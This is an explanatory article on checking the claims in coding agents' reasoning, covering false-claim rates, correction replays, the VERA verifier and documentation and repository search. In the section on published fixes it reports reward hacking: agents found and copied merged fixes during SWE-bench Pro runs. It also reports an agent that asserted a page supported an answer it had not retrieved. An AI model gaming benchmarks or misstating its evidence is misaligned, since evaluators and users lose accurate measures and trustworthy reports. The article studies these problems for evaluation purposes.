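One of the claims came from a task on Ansible, a tool for configuring computers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to change how Ansible manages firewall rules, which the Linux program *iptables* stores in lists called chains. The agent claimed that whenever a check for a rule failed, Ansible must also check that the chain existed. The verifier refuted this using the *iptables* manual, which lists some chains as built in, and a test on an isolated system, which showed that the rule check alone was enough for one of them. The extra check was necessary only for chains that users had created.

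The verifier supported 62,587 claims (81.8%), refuted 8,540 (11.2%) and left 5,410 (7.1%) unresolved. Two of the researchers reviewed all 896 refuted claims from 40 of the runs and agreed that 773 were false, a precision of 86.3%. Applying that precision to all 8,540 refuted claims gives an estimate that 9.6% of the 76,537 claims were false.

This lower bound leaves out any false claims that the verifier marked as supported or left unresolved. If 2% of the supported claims were false, for example, the total would rise to about 11.3%.

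### What the agents got wrong

The verifier refuted 14.7% of claims about fix mechanisms and 13.5% of those about existing code, but only 5.5% of those about requirements. Wang and colleagues explain that SWE-bench Pro task descriptions give the required behaviour in detail, so the agent can usually find it there. The agent has often read only part of the code, though, and a claim about a fix is a prediction of how code that doesn't exist yet will behave. Agents may well make more mistakes about requirements when a user writes only a sentence or two.

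The researchers also classified the 773 confirmed false claims by what was wrong with them. Just over half (53.3%) referred to the right thing but described its behaviour incorrectly. For example, one agent claimed that the JavaScript method `at()` returns 0 when its index is `NaN` ("not a number"), but JavaScript treats that index as 0, so the method returns the first element of the list.

Another 24.7% were true in some cases but stated too broadly, and 10.7% left something out. Only 11.3% referred to the wrong thing or to something that doesn't exist. For example, one agent wrote `MaxConnIdleTime` when the setting is called `ConnMaxIdleTime`.

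A tool that only checked whether the functions, files and settings in a claim exist would therefore miss most of the false claims. The largest group, about a third of the total, misdescribed how existing code behaves, and finding those errors requires reading or running the code. Two thirds of the errors about requirements came from applying a requirement to too many or too few cases.

The newer models solved more tasks, but they also made more false claims.

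| Model | Released | Tasks solved out of 100 | Claims refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 43 | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 64 | 10.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | April 2026 | 44 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 61 | 12.0% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had a lower error rate than its predecessor, but it made so many more claims that the number of refuted ones rose by 60%. Qwen3.8 had 2.3 times as many refuted claims as Qwen3.6. Its error rate also rose, mostly because it made far more claims about existing code. If it had been wrong as often as Qwen3.6 on each type of claim, its overall error rate would still have been 11.7%. A model's error rate can therefore rise because more of its claims are about harder subjects.

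### The false claims behind failed patches

Agents often succeed despite false claims. The verifier refuted at least one claim in 205 of the 212 successful runs (96.7%). The two runs with the most refuted claims, 128 each, both succeeded.

Failed runs averaged 25.2 refuted claims, compared with 17.9 in successful runs, mainly because they contained more claims overall. On the 38 tasks that some models solved and others didn't, the share of refuted claims was 1.9 percentage points higher in the failed runs. The 95% interval is −0.2 to 4.0, so the difference may be due to chance.

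A false claim does no harm if the patch doesn't depend on it or if the agent notices the mistake in time. In one run, Qwen3.8 assumed that a version-number class in the Qt software library treats 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then corrected the assumption when a check it ran failed. Zhao and colleagues found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Error messages and other warning signs were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones, agents responded to at least one while they could still recover.

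To find the claims that did cause harm, two of the researchers divided the 188 failed runs between them. For each run, they first edited the patch so that it passed its tests and met the requirements, which showed them its defects. They then read all of the agent's reasoning for false claims related to those defects. Wang and colleagues call a faulty claim "key" if correcting it would have given the agent a chance to avoid the defect.

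They found 182 key claims, with at least one in 127 of the 188 failed runs (67.6%). The verifier had refuted 4,741 claims in the failed runs, about 26 for every key claim. Of the key claims, 69 concerned existing code, 61 requirements, 50 fix mechanisms and 2 gaps. Agents rarely misunderstood a requirement, but when they did, the mistake was more likely to damage the patch.

One of the key claims about a requirement came from a task on NodeBB, a program for running internet forums. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. Its reasoning on whether tag comparisons should be case-sensitive concluded, "Probably exact." But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could type `LOCKED` and create the reserved tag `locked`.

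Another came from Navidrome, a music server. DeepSeek-V3.2 assumed that a check called `isWritable` protected playlists from all changes by other users. The check protected only the track list, so the agent's patch still let other users overwrite a public playlist's remaining details.

In a study of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, Zhao and colleagues also found that false assumptions cause many failures. Annotators assigned one main cause to each of the 1,184 failures. The most common, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or the computer. One agent saw the message "sudo: not found", which meant a program for running commands as an administrator was missing. The agent instead concluded that it lacked permission to create a shared folder and put the folder in the wrong place.

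That figure is much lower than Wang and colleagues' 67.6%, but the two measure different things. Zhao and colleagues allowed only one cause per failure, and they counted missing knowledge (24.0%) and neglected requirements (14.9%) separately, although both can also lead to false claims. They also found that the decisive error typically came at step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble around step 16. Checking claims during a run might therefore catch some errors before a command fails.

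### What happened after a correction

Wang and colleagues tested the link between claims and defects by replaying the failed runs. They restored each run to just before the agent submitted its patch, sent a message correcting one key claim, and asked the agent to revise the patch. In the Ansible task, the message explained the difference between built-in and user-created chains. The agent then removed the unnecessary check and solved the task.

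In 162 of the 182 replays (89.0%), the agent fixed the defect linked to the claim. The revisions changed a median of 13 lines, compared with 101 in the original patches. But only 34 of the revised patches passed more tests than before, and 21 (11.5%) completed the task.

This is partly because many patches had other defects. Correcting a claim completed the task in 12 of 80 replays (15.0%) when it was the run's only key claim, and in 9 of 102 (8.8%) when there were others. In other cases the agent fixed a real defect that the tests didn't cover, as with the NodeBB tags. When the researchers corrected all the key claims in a run at once, 22 of the 188 failed runs succeeded. That would raise the average share of tasks solved from 53.0% to 58.5%.

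The 89.0% result shows that agents can use an accurate correction well, but an automatic verifier would probably do worse, because the people who wrote the corrections already knew what was wrong with each patch. The same people also judged whether the agent had fixed the patch. The study did not test a neutral message, such as a request to check the patch again, so some agents might have found the defect without being told about the claim.

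### Reviewing one failed run

By these figures, a reviewer who ran the verifier on a failed run would get a list of about 25 refuted claims on average. With a precision of 86.3%, about 22 would be false, and the verifier would have wrongly refuted the other 3.

The verifier refuted 150 of the 182 key claims that the researchers found, a recall of 82.4%. These refuted claims averaged 0.8 per failed run, or about one in every 32 claims on the reviewers' lists. Of the 188 failed runs, 61 had no key claim.

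Suppose a list has 25 claims in random order and exactly one is key. The reviewer would reach it after reading (25 + 1) ÷ 2 = 13 claims on average, which would take 65 minutes at five minutes per claim. Correcting that claim would very likely fix a defect but probably not complete the task.

The reviewer may not know that the run has failed. An average successful run would produce a list of about 18 claims, so a long list is only weak evidence of failure.

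A useful tool would put the important claims first. Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether the final patch still depends on a claim, whether the agent later revised it, and whether it is a guess, such as "Probably exact", that the agent never followed up. They didn't test these checks as filters, but filtering could save a lot of time. If a filter cut the list from 25 claims to 5 without losing the key one, the reviewer would reach it after 3 claims on average, or 15 minutes.

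### What the written reasoning leaves out

In about a third of the failed runs, Wang and colleagues found no false claim directly linked to a defect. In some of those runs, the agent reasoned correctly and then made a mistake while editing. For example, Qwen3.6 wrote a new file for Navidrome by hand in the format used for patches, which states how many lines to add. It wrote 77 instead of 81, so the submitted file was cut short and the program couldn't be built.

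In another run, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly listed `solr_update` among the functions it had to move to a new file. It deleted the function from the old file but never added it to the new one. Even in the 127 runs with key claims, fixes related to those claims made up an average of only 40.1% of the changed lines in the researchers' corrections. Checking the claims alone would not find these mistakes, so a verifier also needs to compare the edits with the reasoning.

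Companies usually hide the full reasoning of their commercial models, so Wang and colleagues used only open-weight ones. An outside reviewer of a commercial agent has to work from its visible messages, its commands and their output, which may contain only some of the claims the agent relied on.

The reasoning a reviewer can see may not show how the model reached its decision either. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) studied this with 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. They looked for pairs in which a model tended to give the same answer to both, matching a general preference for "yes" or "no" on that kind of question.

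For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts and gave the correct reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. One of these answers rested on the claim that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. A verifier would confirm the locations in both chains of reasoning, but checking each chain separately would not reveal that the model had used a different standard in each.

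The share of pairs with this pattern was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. All these models are old now, and the questions had nothing to do with code. The cause is also uncertain. Changing the order of a question may lead a model to recall different facts and so reach a different answer. But Arcuschin and colleagues could partly predict the bias from the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, which suggests that some of the arguments came after the decision.

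The replays show that an agent can repair a defect after someone corrects a related claim, but not that the claim caused the defect. The agent may have written both the false claim and the faulty code because of the same unstated misunderstanding. The difference hardly matters to a reviewer looking for bugs, since the false claim still points to the faulty code.

Omissions matter more when every claim in the reasoning turns out to be true. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases in which a model's reasoning left out important parts of its decision, so a reader couldn't have predicted what the model would do. If an agent never writes down the assumption that led to a faulty edit, a verifier can't check that assumption.

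## Checking claims by searching documentation

The simplest way to give a judge outside evidence is to let it search the web. VERA, the verifier that caught the `logging.shutdown()` error, does this with two calls to a small model. It ranked reasoning chains better than six other graders on all four CodeRQ-Bench datasets, but on three of them searching accounted for less than half of its advantage over a plain judge.

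### How VERA grades a chain

VERA's grading call gives the judge the task, the whole reasoning chain and the final output. The judge also has a web search tool and decides for itself which technical claims to look up. It then returns a whole-number score *r* from 1 to 10 with a short justification, and VERA converts the score to a scale from 0 to 1:

*p* = (*r* − 1) ÷ 9

VERA gives one number for the whole chain, including any claims the judge never looked up. It doesn't list the claims or give a verdict on each.

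Li and colleagues tell the judge in the prompt that "most AI-generated reasoning contains errors" and that most scores should fall between 3 and 7. A 10 means flawless reasoning, a 6 or 7 means one moderate technical error, and a 4 or 5 means an error serious enough to affect the solution. The logging chain's score of 0.333 corresponds to a 4.

The midpoint of 0.5 lies between a 5 and a 6, so a chain with one moderate error still gets a good grade. The warning about errors suits the two code-writing datasets, where 70% and 81% of chains are wrong, better than it suits ClassEval-RE, where only 19% are wrong. Li and colleagues report only ranking measures, which stay the same if the warning lowers all scores equally.

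An ambiguity call then rates two things from 0 to 1. The ambiguity level *a* is 0 if the task has one clear answer and close to 1 if any experienced developer would have to ask questions before starting. The handling score *h* is high if the reasoning names the ambiguity and explains its choice, and low if it silently picks one interpretation. VERA combines them as follows:

- penalty = *a* × min(2*h* − 1, 0) if *a* is at least 0.4, and 0 otherwise
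- final score = max(*p* + penalty, 0)

The term 2*h* − 1 is negative only when *h* is below 0.5, so good handling avoids a penalty but never raises the score. The penalty starts abruptly at the threshold. With *h* = 0, a chain loses nothing if *a* is 0.39 and loses 0.40 if *a* is 0.40. Li and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.4 because it gave the best average results on the same four datasets they used to test VERA, which gives VERA a small advantage.

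### The R configuration case

One CoderEval task shows what the ambiguity call is for. DeepSeek-R1 had to write `_inline_r_setup`, a Python function that takes a piece of code in R, a statistics language. According to the task description, some of R's behaviour can only be configured through options after R has started, and this function sets them, but the description doesn't name the options.

DeepSeek-R1 picked three common settings: a default site for downloading packages, no warnings and no graphics. It planned to put them before the user's code, without noting that they were guesses. The annotators marked the reasoning chain incorrect, but CaSE gave it 3 out of 3 and SocREVAL 4 out of 5.

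VERA's grading call gave it a 6, so *p* = 5 ÷ 9 = 0.556, which would be a good grade. The ambiguity call returned *a* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.2, so the penalty is 0.5 × (2 × 0.2 − 1) = −0.3, and the final score should be about 0.256.

Li and colleagues report 0.466 instead. A penalty of −0.09 would produce that figure, so their software may multiply the penalty by 0.3, but the paper doesn't mention this factor. Both scores are below 0.5, so the chain gets a bad grade either way. The difference could matter in other cases, because with the extra factor no penalty could exceed 0.3, and a chain that got a 9 or 10 from the grading call could never fall below 0.5.

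R's documentation can confirm that such options exist, but it can't show which ones this project needs. A verifier would have to look in the project's repository to find out. Li and colleagues argue that graders should retrieve repository context, documentation, tests and specifications, but VERA has only web search and never opens the repository. Because the project is open source, a search for the function's name might turn up the original code, but that wouldn't work for a private project or a function that nobody has written yet.

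### Results on CodeRQ-Bench

The table gives the AUROC for VERA, a plain judge and the best of the six competing graders on each dataset. The plain judge, one of the six, runs on the same model as VERA, GPT-4o-mini, and just gives the chain an overall score. All figures are averages of three runs.

| Dataset | Chains | Correct chains | Plain judge | Best competitor | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
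| CoderEval-RE | 230 | 70 | 0.543 | 0.570 (SocREVAL) | 0.691 |
| SWEbench-RE | 111 | 21 | 0.511 | 0.578 (SocREVAL) | 0.640 |
| ClassEval-RE | 139 | 112 | 0.496 | 0.625 (AutoRace) | 0.709 |
| DebugBench-RE | 252 | 153 | 0.527 | 0.677 (CaSE) | 0.718 |

Li and colleagues say in their abstract that VERA improves AUROC by up to 0.26, but that is over the weakest competitor on DebugBench-RE. The improvement over the best competitor on each dataset is between 0.04 and 0.12. Given one correct and one incorrect chain, VERA scores the correct one higher about two times in three, so it would still make many mistakes if a developer relied on it to review single chains.

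### How much of the gain comes from searching

Li and colleagues also tested VERA with parts removed, and the results are easiest to compare using Somers' D. Across all pairs of one correct and one incorrect chain, Somers' D is the share in which the correct chain scores higher minus the share in which it scores lower. Here D equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a D of 0.5, and guessing gives 0.

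| Dataset | Plain judge | VERA without search | VERA without the ambiguity call | Full VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval-RE | 0.086 | 0.295 | 0.322 | 0.381 |
| SWEbench-RE | 0.022 | −0.038 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| ClassEval-RE | −0.009 | 0.262 | 0.413 | 0.418 |
| DebugBench-RE | 0.053 | 0.344 | 0.418 | 0.435 |

Without search, VERA still achieves most of its improvement over the plain judge on three datasets. On CoderEval-RE, full VERA scores 0.295 higher than the plain judge, and the version without search achieves 71% of that gain. The share is 64% on ClassEval-RE and 76% on DebugBench-RE. Li and colleagues nevertheless call evidence verification the main source of VERA's improvement, and removing search does hurt more than removing the ambiguity call.

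The version without search keeps the ambiguity call, but that call makes little difference on ClassEval-RE and DebugBench-RE, so most of the early gain on those datasets probably comes from VERA's strict, detailed grading prompt. Li and colleagues didn't test a version with neither search nor the ambiguity call, so nobody can separate the effects exactly.

SWEbench-RE is the exception. Without search, VERA does no better than guessing on this dataset, so the whole gain comes from search. But the dataset has only 21 correct chains, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes D by 2 ÷ 21, or about 0.095. Three or four such moves would match the 0.318 improvement from search. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 0.56 for full VERA's D on this dataset. Averaging three runs evens out the randomness in the judge's answers, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty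 from having so few correct chains.

### Published fixes as a source of the gain

The judge may have found fixes for the problems as well as documentation. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each SWE-bench problem comes from a resolved GitHub issue and is paired with the change that fixed it. Both the issue and the fix are public, so a judge that searches for an error message from the issue could find the discussion, follow a link to the fix and compare the reasoning with it.

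Finding the published fix would make the judge look better than it is, because the annotators who labelled these chains could consult the same reference solution. A developer checking a new patch has no published fix to compare it with.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides this kind of leak into three levels. A search can return links that show a benchmark's name or question identifiers, pages that contain the question's context, or pages that contain the answer. For a SWE-bench problem, these could be, in order, a copy of the dataset, the GitHub issue and the merged fix.

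Coding agents do find such fixes. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. A model reviewed 731 runs in which Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max worked on SWE-bench Pro. It judged that in 57% of them the agent had found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost exactly. In another 9%, the agent had found the fix in the repository's history.

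Cursor then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The block also covered ordinary documentation, which may explain some of the drop. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so weaker models may be less likely to look for fixes. VERA's GPT-4o-mini is much older still, but a judge needs little skill to search for an issue's title and open the first result.

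Some evaluators now control for this when they test coding agents. Epoch AI, for example, allows no network access and deletes all history after the date of the issue, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Li and colleagues report no such control for VERA. They also don't report how often the judge searched or which pages it opened, so it is unclear how much of the gain on SWEbench-RE came from documentation.

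Researchers could settle this with a fairly easy experiment: run VERA on the same chains with open search and with search limited to official documentation sites. If D stayed near 0.28 with the limited search, the documentation would be enough to explain the gain. If it fell back to about 0, the judge had probably been relying on the issue pages and fixes. A test on private repositories would be stricter, because the judge could not find the fixes by searching.

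### Search compared with a better prompt

No one appears to have published a replication of VERA with a current model. The closest independent test is older and concerns general knowledge. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges pairs of long factual answers, with errors inserted into one answer in each pair. The judge had to pick the better answer, so guessing would be right half the time.

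Their search system checks each answer claim by claim, as Wang and colleagues did, but against web search results. A model then uses all the results to choose between the answers.

A GPT-4o judge with a one-line prompt picked the right answer 63% of the time, and adding the search system raised this to 81%. But GPT-4o with a longer prompt, which told it to write its own answer first, reached 78% without searching, and adding the search system to that judge gave 80%. The two versions with search scored about the same because they use the original judge's decision only when no tool seems useful, which happened in at most 2.2% of cases on the datasets the tools were built for. It is therefore fairer to compare the roughly 80% with search to the 78% with a good prompt than to the 63% with a one-line prompt.

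A better prompt achieved most of what the full system did, as it did with VERA on three of its datasets. Anyone who wants to show that search helps should compare it with the best prompt they can write, as Findeis and colleagues recommend.

Search may have added little here because GPT-4o already knew many of the facts. It should help more with a library the model hardly knows. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from code writing. An API is the set of functions a library offers to other programs, and the researchers also use the word for a single function. They gave models short pieces of code with one library call missing, and the output the finished code should produce. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini, the model behind VERA, filled in the missing call correctly.

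| Library | No documentation | Five pages found by search | Only the right page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis, a less common library for data analysis | 28% | 63% | 85% |
| Pandas, a very popular one | 62% | 83% | 93% |

The documentation helped more with Ibis, and imperfect search also hurt results more there. These numbers are optimistic because each page included the example the researchers had used to make the task, so the missing call was often there to copy. Writing a call also differs from judging a claim, but both depend on finding the right page and understanding it.

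### How documentation search fails

A search exposes a false claim only if the judge looks the claim up, finds the right page and reads it correctly, and the page covers the case. Suppose the chances of meeting these four conditions are 80%, 90%, 90% and 70%, each given that the earlier ones are met. The search would then expose about 45% of false claims (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7). Raising any one of these chances to 100% would still leave at least 35% undetected.

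VERA's judge searches only when it thinks a claim needs checking, so it has little reason to check a false claim that it also believes. Automatic rules can also fail to trigger a search. *DeepGroundRepair* (2026) describes an earlier system, DAG++, that decides whether to retrieve documentation based on whether a function exists and how confident the model is. `logging.shutdown()` exists and is well known, so such a rule might well have skipped retrieving its documentation.

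Searching for everything can make some answers less accurate, because results can distract a model that already knows the answer. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a study of when models should use tools, includes cases where this happened with web search. When asked about "Sky Blue", the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B got a perfect factuality score without search and a lower one with it.

Chen and colleagues measured how often search found the right page among 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries. They compared keyword search with embedding models. Keyword search ranks pages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Embedding models turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

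Keyword search put the right page in its top five for 72–94% of the tasks, depending on the library and on small errors that the researchers added to the pages. The better of two embedding models did so for 21–72%. When the researchers deleted the example code from the pages, no method exceeded 33%. The queries consisted of code, and without the examples, the pages shared few words with them.

Another test used plain-English descriptions of what the code should do as queries. For the library Polars, keyword search found the right page in its top five results only 31% of the time. A claim that names its function, such as "`logging.shutdown()` closes all handlers", should be much easier to look up than one that only describes behaviour, such as "the library closes its connections automatically". To check the second kind, a verifier may first have to find the function in the code.

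A model can also choose the wrong page when the search returns the right one too. In one Polars task, the search returned the pages for both `starts_with` and `ends_with`, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used `ends_with` where it needed `starts_with`. It solved the task when it saw only the `starts_with` page. A verifier that made this mistake could reject a true claim and cite a real page as its evidence.

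Documentation often has only one example per function, and it may not match the case in question. Chen and colleagues tested this on 133 functions from Ivy, a machine learning library. They gave models the right page for each function, but with an example that didn't match the task. The pages still helped. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, solved 66% of the tasks with them and 44% without. But when the researchers deleted the mismatched example and left the rest of the page, the model solved 78%.

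The models often copied the example instead of following the description. One task needed the setting "SAME", which controls how a function treats the edges of its input, but the page's only example used "VALID", and the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B copied it. After the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting, the model correctly chose "SAME". A newer type of model that reasons before answering did slightly better with the mismatched example than without it, so current models may be less prone to this error.

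If a page doesn't mention the case, the right verdict is "unresolved", but a model may treat the page as proof anyway. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a work of art on a published list. The agent fetched a page but got only an introductory sentence and none of the entries. It then said that the work was number 17 on the list and that "the article states it directly".

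VERA's output would make such an error hard to notice. The judge returns one score and a brief justification, with no separate verdict for claims it couldn't settle. A 5 could mean that the judge found a page that contradicts the reasoning, or that it found nothing and chose a number in the middle. The developer would need to correct the reasoning in the first case and look for evidence elsewhere in the second.

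## Checking claims by reading the repository

A verifier that can open a project's files can check claims that no public documentation covers, including claims about private code. In one test with a strong model, though, access to the files improved accuracy only when the model also had to trace the code and cite it before giving a verdict.

### The Django format() case

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, describe two patches for the web framework Django. Both try to fix the code that writes a year as two digits, which went wrong for years before 1000. They change the same function in the file `dateformat.py`:

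- Patch 1 calls `format(self.data.year, "04d")` to write the year with four digits, then keeps the last two characters.
- Patch 2 divides the year by 100 and writes the remainder with two digits, without calling any function.

Python's built-in `format()` function returns "0476" when given the number 476 and the code "04d", so patch 1 would produce "76". Patch 2 also produces "76". An agent with access to the whole repository, but no instructions on how to reason, concluded that the patches produce identical results.

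The two patches behave differently because `dateformat.py` defines its own `format()` at line 340. Python looks for a name inside the function first, then in the rest of the file, and only then among the built-ins, so patch 1 calls Django's `format()` instead of the built-in one. Django's version expects a date and treats the "d" in "04d" as a request for the day of the month. The number 476 has no day, so the program stops with an error. The test for years before 1000 fails with patch 1 and passes with patch 2.

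This is an example of shadowing, where a name defined nearby hides another with the same spelling. A second agent, which had to fill in a template while it worked, searched the file for `def format` and found the definition. The first agent also had access to the definition, which was in the file that both patches edit, but it never checked which `format()` the code would call. Searching the documentation could have made the mistake worse, since Python's documentation confirms what the first agent believed about the built-in function.

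### Four ways to find code

A verifier that looks for Django's `format()` can find it with one search. It is harder to find everything relevant to a claim, and each search method misses different things.

| Method | What it returns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | Every line that contains a string, including comments and configuration files | Which of several things with the same name a line refers to, and code that uses another name |
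| Symbol lookup | The definition of a name and the places that refer to it | Mentions in comments, text strings and configuration, and names the program builds while running |
| Dependency graph | Functions that call each other, or files that import each other | Calls that the tool can't work out from the source code, and configuration files |
| Embedding search | Passages with a similar meaning to the question | Exact names, and parts of a function that ended up in another passage |

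Some code escapes all of these methods. For example, `getattr(self, "on_" + event)()` builds a function's name while the program is running. If `event` is "login", this line calls `on_login`, but a search for `on_login` won't find the call because that name doesn't appear in the line.

When code is generated, calls to a method can be easy to find even though its definition isn't in the repository. For example, if a Django model has a `status` field with a fixed set of choices, Django automatically adds a `get_status_display()` method. Searching the project for the method's definition finds nothing, so a careless verifier might reject a true claim that the method exists.

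These gaps matter most for negative claims, such as "nothing calls this function, so I can delete it". Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested such claims on asciinema, a Python program that records terminal sessions. They used Joern, a tool that works out from the source code which functions call which. According to Joern's call graph, 123 of the program's 134 functions could never run, but 113 of those did run when the researchers executed the program.

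Many of the missing calls don't look like calls in the source. A `with` block in Python runs setup and cleanup functions without naming them, and an expression that seems to read a stored value may run a function. One missing call can also disconnect every function below it in the graph. Adding four calls connected 50 of the 113 functions. Joern probably does better on most programs than on these, because the researchers chose programs where its graph disagreed with one that people had drawn by hand.

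A tool that maps which functions call which may omit a call without warning the user. In *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* (2026), a Java program chooses a class by a name stored in a variable, and the analysis tool OPAL silently leaves the call to that class out of its graph. If a verifier finds no callers in such a graph, the safest verdict on the claim "nothing calls this function" is usually "unresolved".

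### Which method works best

The published comparisons disagree, partly because they test different tasks. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) compared text search with a language server, a program that lets code editors jump to a definition or list its references. Claude Opus 4.8 had to list every call to five functions in *requests*, a popular Python library. Precision was 0.76 with text search and 1.00 with the language server, while recall was about 0.66 with both.

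The perfect precision is less impressive than it looks, because Xu took the correct answers from pyright, the same language server the agent used. A call that pyright couldn't detect would count as a false positive if the agent found it with text search, and wouldn't count as a miss if the agent didn't find it.

The language server's advantage also depended on how distinctive the names were. For `decodeBase64`, a function in the web framework *hono*, text search was perfect. For `parseAccept` in the same project, text search had a precision of only 0.07, so the language server helped a lot. But text search was better for renaming functions across several files, because comments and strings can contain the old name and reference lookup ignores them. A verifier should therefore use text search to check a claim like "I have replaced every mention of the old name".

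Dependency graphs help when a problem shows up far from its cause. Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Agents See Code?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, reports of 152 bugs in the Linux kernel and asked for the ten files most likely to contain each bug. With ordinary tools such as text search, the right file was on the list for 71.7% of the bugs. Four kinds of map, based on the code's structure, calls, imports or comments, raised this to 75.7–77.0%, and a combined map raised it to 82.9%.

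In one of these cases, the kernel froze while copying files to a network drive. The fault was two layers below the code the bug report described, and only the call graph led the agent there. In another, a Wi-Fi card stopped working when the computer went to sleep. No direct call connected the faulty driver to the symptom, so the call graph led the agent to the wrong files, while a keyword search ranked the driver first.

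On 253 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the agent also had to write the fix, the maps made little difference. The agent solved 49.0% of the tasks without a map and between 44.3% and 50.6% with one. It often found the right file but wrote the wrong patch. No map covered fixes in configuration files such as YAML. The agents with maps also had instructions to use them, so the results reflect the instructions as well as the maps.

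Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, asked four models 720 questions about 15 Python projects. Agents with embedding search answered 65.2% correctly, compared with 46.2% for agents that sent a second agent to explore with text search. But 41.8% of the second group's failures happened when the two agents passed work between them, so text search itself may not have been the main problem. The gap was 50 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 6 to 11 for the other three models.

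Text search remains the usual choice. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found it in 8 of 13 coding agents, while only one offered embedding search as a tool the model could call. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) gives some reason for this. An agent based on text search included the right function in its top five guesses 83.2% of the time, compared with 59.5% for a graph-based agent. Agents given the option of using a call graph rarely did.

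### A template that asks for evidence

The template that led the second agent to Django's `format()` is part of a method that Ugare and Chandra call semi-formal reasoning. The agent still writes in ordinary English, but it has to fill in a form. To compare two patches, it must:

1. state what each patch changes and what the tests check
2. say for each test whether it passes with each patch, tracing the code to explain why
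3. give a test whose result differs between the patches, or explain why there is none
4. draw a conclusion from these results.

The form defines two patches as equivalent if every test gives the same result with both. This is weaker than requiring identical behavior on every possible input, which no general procedure can decide. Another version, for questions about code, requires a table of every function the agent examined, with file and line numbers. The agent must also state what evidence would exist if the opposite answer were true, and whether it found any.

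No program checks what the agent writes, unlike in methods that turn claims into formal facts. The agents could read files and run short scripts to test general Python behavior, but they couldn't run the project's code or tests. They also couldn't use Git, the tool that stores a project's history, so they couldn't look up the official fix there.

In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 compared 170 pairs of patches that coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified issues. Ugare and Chandra deliberately chose difficult pairs, including patches that looked alike but had different test results. Accuracy was 78.2% without the template and 88.8% with it. Claude took an average of 28 steps with the template, compared with 10 without it.

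The percentages imply that 100 of the pairs were equivalent and 70 were not. With the template, the agent called 7 equivalent pairs different, down from 22, but it still missed 12 real differences, down from 15. Most of the gain therefore came from avoiding false alarms, whereas the Django case was a missed difference.

### What access added and what the template added

A second experiment used 200 patches by one coding agent, half of them correct. The model saw the official fix and had to decide whether the new patch would give the same test results. Such a comparison could replace test runs when training coding agents. The table shows the accuracy of two models from late 2025.

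| What the model had | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue and both patches, in one call | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Free exploration of the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploration with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

In the last two rows, the model could also read the tests that the official fix had to pass. A program that only measured text similarity between the patches got 73% right, using a threshold that the researchers had chosen on the same patches.

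For Opus 4.5, exploring the repository was no better than reading the changed files in a single call. The results differed by half a percentage point, or one patch out of 200. The template then added six points, or 12 patches. Sonnet 4.5 gained 2.5 points from exploration and another 7 from the template.

This fits the Django case, where the first agent could have opened the right file but saw no reason to doubt its assumption. The template required the agent to check definitions. But it also roughly doubled the number of steps, and Ugare and Chandra didn't test an agent told only to keep investigating for as long. Some of the gain may come from the extra steps rather than from the template's specific requirements.

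The results on other tasks are less consistent. RubberDuckBench is a set of 15 questions about code in Python, Java and C++. Two other models graded the answers using experts' marking guides. Defects4J is a collection of real bugs in Java projects. The agent saw a failing test but not its error message, and had to find the faulty lines. The table gives the share of 90 bugs for which the agent's guesses covered every place that needed a fix.

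| Task | Model | Free exploration | With the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code questions, average score | Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| Code questions, average score | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| Java bugs, first guess | Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 34.4% |
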